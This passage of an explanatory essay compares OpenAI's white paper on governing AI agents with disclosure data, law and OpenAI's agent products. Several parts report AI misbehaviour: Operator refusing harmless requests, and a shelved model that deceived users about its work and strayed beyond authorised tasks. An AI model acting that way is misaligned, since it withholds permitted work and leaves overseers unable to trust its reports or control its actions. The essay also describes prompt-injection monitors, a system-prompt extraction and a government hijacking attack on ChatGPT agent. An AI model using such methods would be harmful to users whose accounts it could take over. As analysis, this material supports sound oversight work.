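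Gillian Hadfield, one of the white paper's advisers, also co-wrote the *Science* article. A person can support baseline practices today and also support banning some future agents.

### What developers disclose

The two editions of the AI Agent Index offer some evidence on how well voluntary disclosure works. For the first, Casper and colleagues documented 67 agents available or announced by the end of 2024. They filled in a 33-field card for each agent from public information and invited the developers to correct it. About 70% of the agents had public documentation and 49% had public code. Only 19.4% had a published safety policy, 7.5% had published results from internal safety evaluations, and 9% had them from external evaluations.

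The 2025 edition covers fewer agents in more depth. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 widely used or otherwise prominent general-purpose agents and recorded 45 fields for each, as of 31 December 2025. They gave the companies four weeks to respond, but developers of only four agents offered substantive comments. Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 had no public information. Half of the agents had a published safety or trust framework, but 25 had no published internal safety results.

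The first edition included many academic projects and specialised tools, while the second concentrated on prominent products, often from large companies that already had policies. The higher share with a safety framework therefore does not show progress since 2024.

The 2025 figures can be set against OpenAI's seven practices, although Staufer and colleagues didn't design the index for this purpose.

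| Practice | What public information showed about the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Evaluating suitability | Four had a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to its underlying model. Nine reported results on capability benchmarks. |
| Constraining actions and requiring approval | Three tools for developers required confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files. Four browser agents required it only for high-risk steps such as payments. |
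| Default behaviours | The index has no comparable figure. |
| Legibility | Ten showed detailed records of their actions and reasoning. Six showed only summaries of their reasoning. |
| Automatic monitoring | The index doesn't count agents that have a second AI system checking them. |
| Attributability | Seven published stable technical details that let websites recognise them. For 21, there was no documented policy of disclosing by default that they were AI. |
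| Interruptibility | Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others had none, although they could run autonomously. |

Stopping an agent is the best documented of these practices, but a stop button may not meet OpenAI's standard, which requires the agent to leave its task in a harmless state. On some business platforms, customers can't stop one agent without stopping them all. On attributability, the seven agents' technical details identify the product making a request but not the person who sent it. The white paper called for identifying that person in high-stakes dealings.

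For the index, Staufer and colleagues examined public information and didn't test the agents' behaviour, so a company may have run evaluations that it never published. The figures show that voluntary disclosure is patchy, but not how safe the agents are. They also aren't a test of OpenAI's paper, since most of these companies never promised to follow it.

One of the index's case studies shows a gap in the white paper. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers create agents by filling in templates. Actions need human approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use of its templates, and its customers can't inspect the underlying model. Both have some claim to be the deployer, so the white paper doesn't settle which of them should have insisted on approval.

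Another case suggests that other businesses may enforce practices that regulators don't. Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity, had the highest level of autonomy in the index and no published safety evaluation of its own. Amazon objected that Comet didn't identify itself as an agent, and took Perplexity to court. OpenAI's paper predicted roughly this kind of pressure from third parties, though it described them refusing to deal with an unidentified agent, not suing its maker.

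### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to making some of the seven practices compulsory, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would normally qualify, while one that books holidays would not. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including a stop button or similar way to stop them safely, which is close to OpenAI's idea of interruptibility. Kolt also notes the Act's duties on monitoring, record-keeping and transparency, which partly overlap with legibility. The monitoring duty requires companies to track how their products perform after release, but it doesn't require a second AI system to check each action.

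The Act's duties take effect in stages, and it's unclear how well they will suit agents. According to Raji and Bashir, the legal scholar Saloustrou argues that the Act's criteria for what counts as an agent are vague and that it will be hard to apply to systems that make decisions outside predefined limits.

In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers of some powerful models to make disclosures to the government, but it is no longer in force. State laws have partly replaced it. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar publication and reporting duties from January 2027.

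These state laws cover how developers manage severe risks from their models. They don't require a company that deploys a shopping agent to seek approval before a purchase, keep a ledger for the user or run an automatic monitor. Neither the state laws nor the EU Act requires each running copy of an agent to carry an identifier that leads back to its user. The seven practices therefore remain largely optional for most everyday agents, though companies that neglect them can still be liable under ordinary law, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's mistake.

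## Whether OpenAI's agent products follow the seven practices

Few legal duties applied to everyday agents, so OpenAI was largely free to decide how far to follow its own proposals when it began selling them. Its first agent, Operator (January 2025), used a web browser by looking at the screen and moving a cursor. ChatGPT agent (July 2025) added longer research tasks, a terminal for running code, and access to accounts such as Google Drive. Dots, launched on 29 September 2026, are "always-on" agents. Each dot has its own computer and keeps working towards its user's goals across the apps the user connects. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide in December.

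Across Operator, ChatGPT agent and dots, only human approval fully matches what Shavit and colleagues proposed. The products partly follow the other six practices. OpenAI published test results for Operator and ChatGPT agent in their system cards, but the evidence on dots comes mostly from product announcements and news reports, so conclusions about dots are less certain.

| Practice | What the white paper proposed | What the products do | Match |
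|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating suitability | Test whether the agent can do the intended task reliably in realistic conditions. | OpenAI tested sample tasks, refusals and attacks. It can't test every task a user might set. | Partial |
| Constraining actions and requiring approval | Block some actions, and require approval for high-stakes ones. | Operator and ChatGPT agent refuse some tasks, such as bank transfers. All three products seek approval for purchases. | Full |
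| Default behaviours | Cause little disruption, and ask when the user's wishes are unclear. | Operator and ChatGPT agent ask before consequential steps. OpenAI's tests of their safeguards don't cover unclear wishes. | Partial |
| Legibility | Show the agent's reasoning and a ledger of its actions. | Users can follow the work on screen, but OpenAI shows summaries in place of its models' full reasoning. | Partial |
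| Automatic monitoring | Have a second AI system check the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's goals. | Monitors look mainly for prompt injections and misuse. Dots also have a separate check before they act. | Partial |
| Attributability | Let third parties trace high-stakes actions to an accountable person or organisation. | ChatGPT agent's web requests identify OpenAI but not the user. | Partial |
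| Interruptibility | Let the user stop the agent and its sub-agents at any time, with a fallback for unfinished work. | Users can stop Operator and ChatGPT agent or take over from them. Their documented safeguards include no fallback. | Partial |

### Buying the cheesecake supplies

Suppose the user who wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake gives the job to ChatGPT agent. The agent can probably put cream cheese in an online basket without asking. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, Willison (2025) quoted hidden instructions that Johann Rehberger had extracted from Operator. They required a final confirmation before purchases, deletions, messages and other steps with outside effects, but not before adding items to a basket. In *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that it trained the agent to follow a similar rule and ask before finalising anything that affects the outside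 world.

The agent therefore stops at the checkout. The user can look over the order, then correct it or tell the agent to go ahead. If the agent is about to buy a plane ticket to Japan by mistake, the user can find out before paying.

The agent should refuse some requests, such as one to move money from savings when the user's current account is empty. OpenAI also trained it not to gamble or deal in regulated goods, and blocked it from some websites linked to illegal activity.

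If the agent opens the user's email to look for a discount code, a safeguard called watch mode comes on for the rest of the task and pauses the agent whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This resembles a suggestion by Shavit and colleagues that agents periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorises them.

Automated monitors check for prompt injections, such as instructions on a recipe page for the agent to send the user's address to a stranger. To limit what an attacker could steal, OpenAI disabled ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch and restricted what the agent's terminal could fetch from the internet.

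According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the user can interrupt the agent, take over the browser or stop the task at any point. Sherwood News said users could likewise take over from Operator, but expected them to spend longer supervising the early version than doing the task themselves.

Dots can make purchases through a digital wallet that OpenAI launched in November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan, according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. The user checks the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. The wallet pays with a token instead of the card number and records the purchase. This is probably a stronger safeguard than ChatGPT agent's confirmation, which depends on the model to trigger it. A hijacked dot presumably couldn't supply a fingerprint,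 although it might still mislead the user about what to approve.

OpenAI expects to loosen this arrangement eventually by letting users approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time period. Shavit and colleagues had asked whether some actions, such as forming legal contracts, should always need the user's approval. A purchase is a contract, and OpenAI appears to consider advance approval sufficient.

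### How often the safeguards worked

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of the model without safeguards on 100 requests like those the company expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes, eight of which were easy to undo within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On a separate set of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation an average of 92% of the time when it should have.

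OpenAI later compared ChatGPT agent with two versions of Operator, the original built on GPT-4o and a replacement built on o3. Higher scores are better in every comparison.

| What OpenAI measured | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
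| Ignores irrelevant instructions on web pages, in scenarios from earlier attack testing | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resists attempts to steal data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resists attempts to make it fetch data and hand it over | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator on four of the five measures. A gap of a point or two probably means little, because OpenAI had earlier reported confirmation rates of 92% and 94% for the same two Operator models. OpenAI also considered ChatGPT agent's 91% confirmation rate an underestimate, because the test wrongly counted many cases as failures. The agent asked for confirmation on every financial transaction.

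The drop in refusals of account transfers and similar tasks, from 98% to 89%, is harder to dismiss. OpenAI didn't give the number of test cases, so some of the gap could be chance, and an agent that fails to refuse a transfer may still ask before completing it. Even so, the newer and more capable product was apparently less reliable at refusing one of the few kinds of task OpenAI had ruled out altogether.

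ChatGPT agent's resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on the attack. It ignored 99.5% of synthetic attacks when it read web pages as text, but only 67% of attempts to make it fetch sensitive data. These figures are for the model alone, and an attack that gets past it must still get past the monitors and the user.

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 attack scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of the model. Of these, 23% worked on the final version, compared with 62% with no safeguards and 47% with only written instructions. A separate monitor caught 99% of 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions, in which testers deliberately try to break a system, and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. After one such session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. Such updates help block known attacks, but the lower initial rate suggests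 that the monitor may do noticeably worse on new ones.

All this work on hijacking goes beyond the seven practices. Operator's caution also led it to refuse some harmless requests. On a standard test that includes them, it avoided unnecessary refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI has less control when another company deploys its model. In March 2025 it offered Operator's model to selected developers, who could change the standing instructions and so weaken some safeguards. OpenAI kept some of its safety checks in place. The model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of general computer use, and OpenAI warned that it wasn't yet highly reliable on tasks outside a browser. It recommended human oversight and an isolated environment. This guidance fits the white paper's advice on suitability, but leaves developers to carry out much of that advice.

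### Approval when nobody is watching

Watch mode requires the user to be present, but people buy an always-on agent so that they can do something else. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes letting users define what a dot can do on its own, through settings called Custom Rules, and adding a separate check before a dot acts. Users still approve some steps. In one example, a dot detects that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

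Amazon's coding agent Kiro has moved in the same direction. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro*, analysed a week of sessions in its command-line version. Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had switched approvals off from the start. Together with users' complaints about constant prompts, the high approval rate supports the white paper's concern that users may approve requests without properly reviewing them. It doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the requests, since most may have deserved approval. Kiro now has an option that lets another AI model approve routine actions, block those it judges unsafe, and refer uncertain cases to the user.

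This is closer to the automatic monitoring that Shavit and colleagues had in mind than Operator's monitor was. Operator's monitor checked the screen for signs of an attack, so it wouldn't necessarily have detected an agent buying the wrong thing by mistake.

The white paper also identifies a privacy problem with monitoring, because a deployer might have to keep sensitive records. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI is previewing a way to monitor for risky activity while discarding business customers' data immediately after processing. If it works, customers will have one less reason to resist monitoring. However, discarding the data will leave less to examine if a problem is discovered months later.

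### Summaries in place of reasoning

OpenAI departed from the white paper's suggestion of showing users an agent's reasoning when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It hid the original chain of thought and showed users a summary written by the model.

OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning as reasons for hiding that reasoning from users. It argued that the reasoning is a useful warning sign only if the model can express its thoughts freely. Training the model to keep its reasoning presentable could teach it to hide bad intentions, but without that training, some of the reasoning might be unfit to show to users. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

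This decision has some support in the white paper, which cautions that written reasoning may be long and inaccurate. A summary is shorter but no more accurate, and summarizing can leave things out. OpenAI also has a competitive reason to keep the reasoning private, but that doesn't benefit the user. Overall, the decision moves oversight from the user to OpenAI, which can read reasoning that the user can't.

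The paper's other proposal for legibility, a ledger of actions, doesn't require OpenAI to reveal any reasoning. ChatGPT Wallet's purchase records are a small example of such a ledger.

### Whose request it is

According to OpenAI's instructions for website owners, ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests. A site can use OpenAI's public key to check that a request came from the agent. The signature identifies OpenAI's service but not the user or the session, so a site would have to ask OpenAI which user was responsible for a request.

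OpenAI has a separate identifier for people who use other companies' products built on its models. The developer of such a product can send OpenAI a code for each user, made by scrambling a username or email address so that OpenAI can't read it. The code helps OpenAI tell a misbehaving user from the developer's other customers. OpenAI recommends sending the code but doesn't require it, and the shop or bank that deals with the agent doesn't see the code.

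The gap may matter less than it seems for purchases, because a card issuer knows whose card it is. When agents send messages or post on forums, they leave no similar record linking them to a person.

A signature also makes an agent easier to block. Steele reports that Amazon moved to block Meta's shopping agent, Muse, and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents' access to its digital platforms. If businesses turn away agents that identify themselves, developers will have less reason to make their agents identifiable. OpenAI has published a guide for businesses on supporting customers who use agents, partly to secure access for the agents.

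### Stopping halfway

A user can stop ChatGPT agent, and confirmations reduce the damage from stopping it early. If a user stops the agent before it pays for the cheesecake supplies, the only result is an unpaid order. Confirmations help less with the white paper's example of a half-arranged meeting, because asking permission before each email doesn't help the people who have already received one.

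The two system cards include safeguards such as pauses, refusals and human takeover, but not the prepared fallback that Shavit and colleagues wanted for such cases. They also don't explain how a user would stop sub-agents. The missing fallback could matter more for dots, which take on continuing responsibilities. A user who switches one off may leave several jobs unfinished at once, and it is unclear what happens to those jobs.

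### Outside testing and a shelved model

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by two government institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT agent and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws. By exploiting both and hijacking the agent, its testers could take control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

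The attack got past several of OpenAI's AI-based protections. The white paper had warned that attacks could get past monitors. The attack also shows a limit of attributability, because an investigator who traced the activity to the user's account would have blamed the victim.

The UK AI Security Institute tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, with unusual access that included the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. It submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its products, enforcement and monitors in response. The institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. This account comes from OpenAI, and the testing was voluntary, but OpenAI also disclosed that an attack on its own product had a 50% success rate, which a company seeking only good publicity would be unlikely to do.

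In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) adds that it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI launched dots the next day on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which it described as much better aligned.

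Those faults would have undermined several of the seven practices. Confirmations in Operator and ChatGPT agent depend on the model stopping to ask, and a model that goes beyond its authorised task may not stop. If a model misreports its work, its summaries are unreliable, which is a good reason to have ordinary software keep independent ledgers. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of OpenAI's testing keeping an unsuitable model out of its agents, although OpenAI both set the standard and judged the result.

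### Whether the white paper shaped the products

Neither OpenAI nor Shavit and colleagues are known to have credited the white paper for a product decision. The white paper isn't among the seven references in the *Operator System Card*. OpenAI wrote that it chose Operator's safeguards based on how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Shavit and colleagues had similarly argued that actions a user reviews only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those needing approval.

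Some of the same people worked on the white paper and Operator. The *Operator System Card* thanks Sandhini Agarwal, Lama Ahmad, Alex Beutel and David Robinson, who all co-wrote the white paper, and two others whom the white paper thanks for their advice. They may well have brought the white paper's ideas to Operator, or they may equally have written down in 2023 what OpenAI's safety staff already thought and then built products on the same assumptions.

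Other companies' products don't show whether the white paper influenced agent design. Giri and Raina explain Kiro's new approval system by citing user complaints and usage data, and the 2025 AI Agent Index found that several developers' agents ask for confirmation before sensitive steps. In the white paper, Shavit and colleagues called human approval a standard way to limit serious failures, so OpenAI's product teams and its competitors could have thought of it without the paper.
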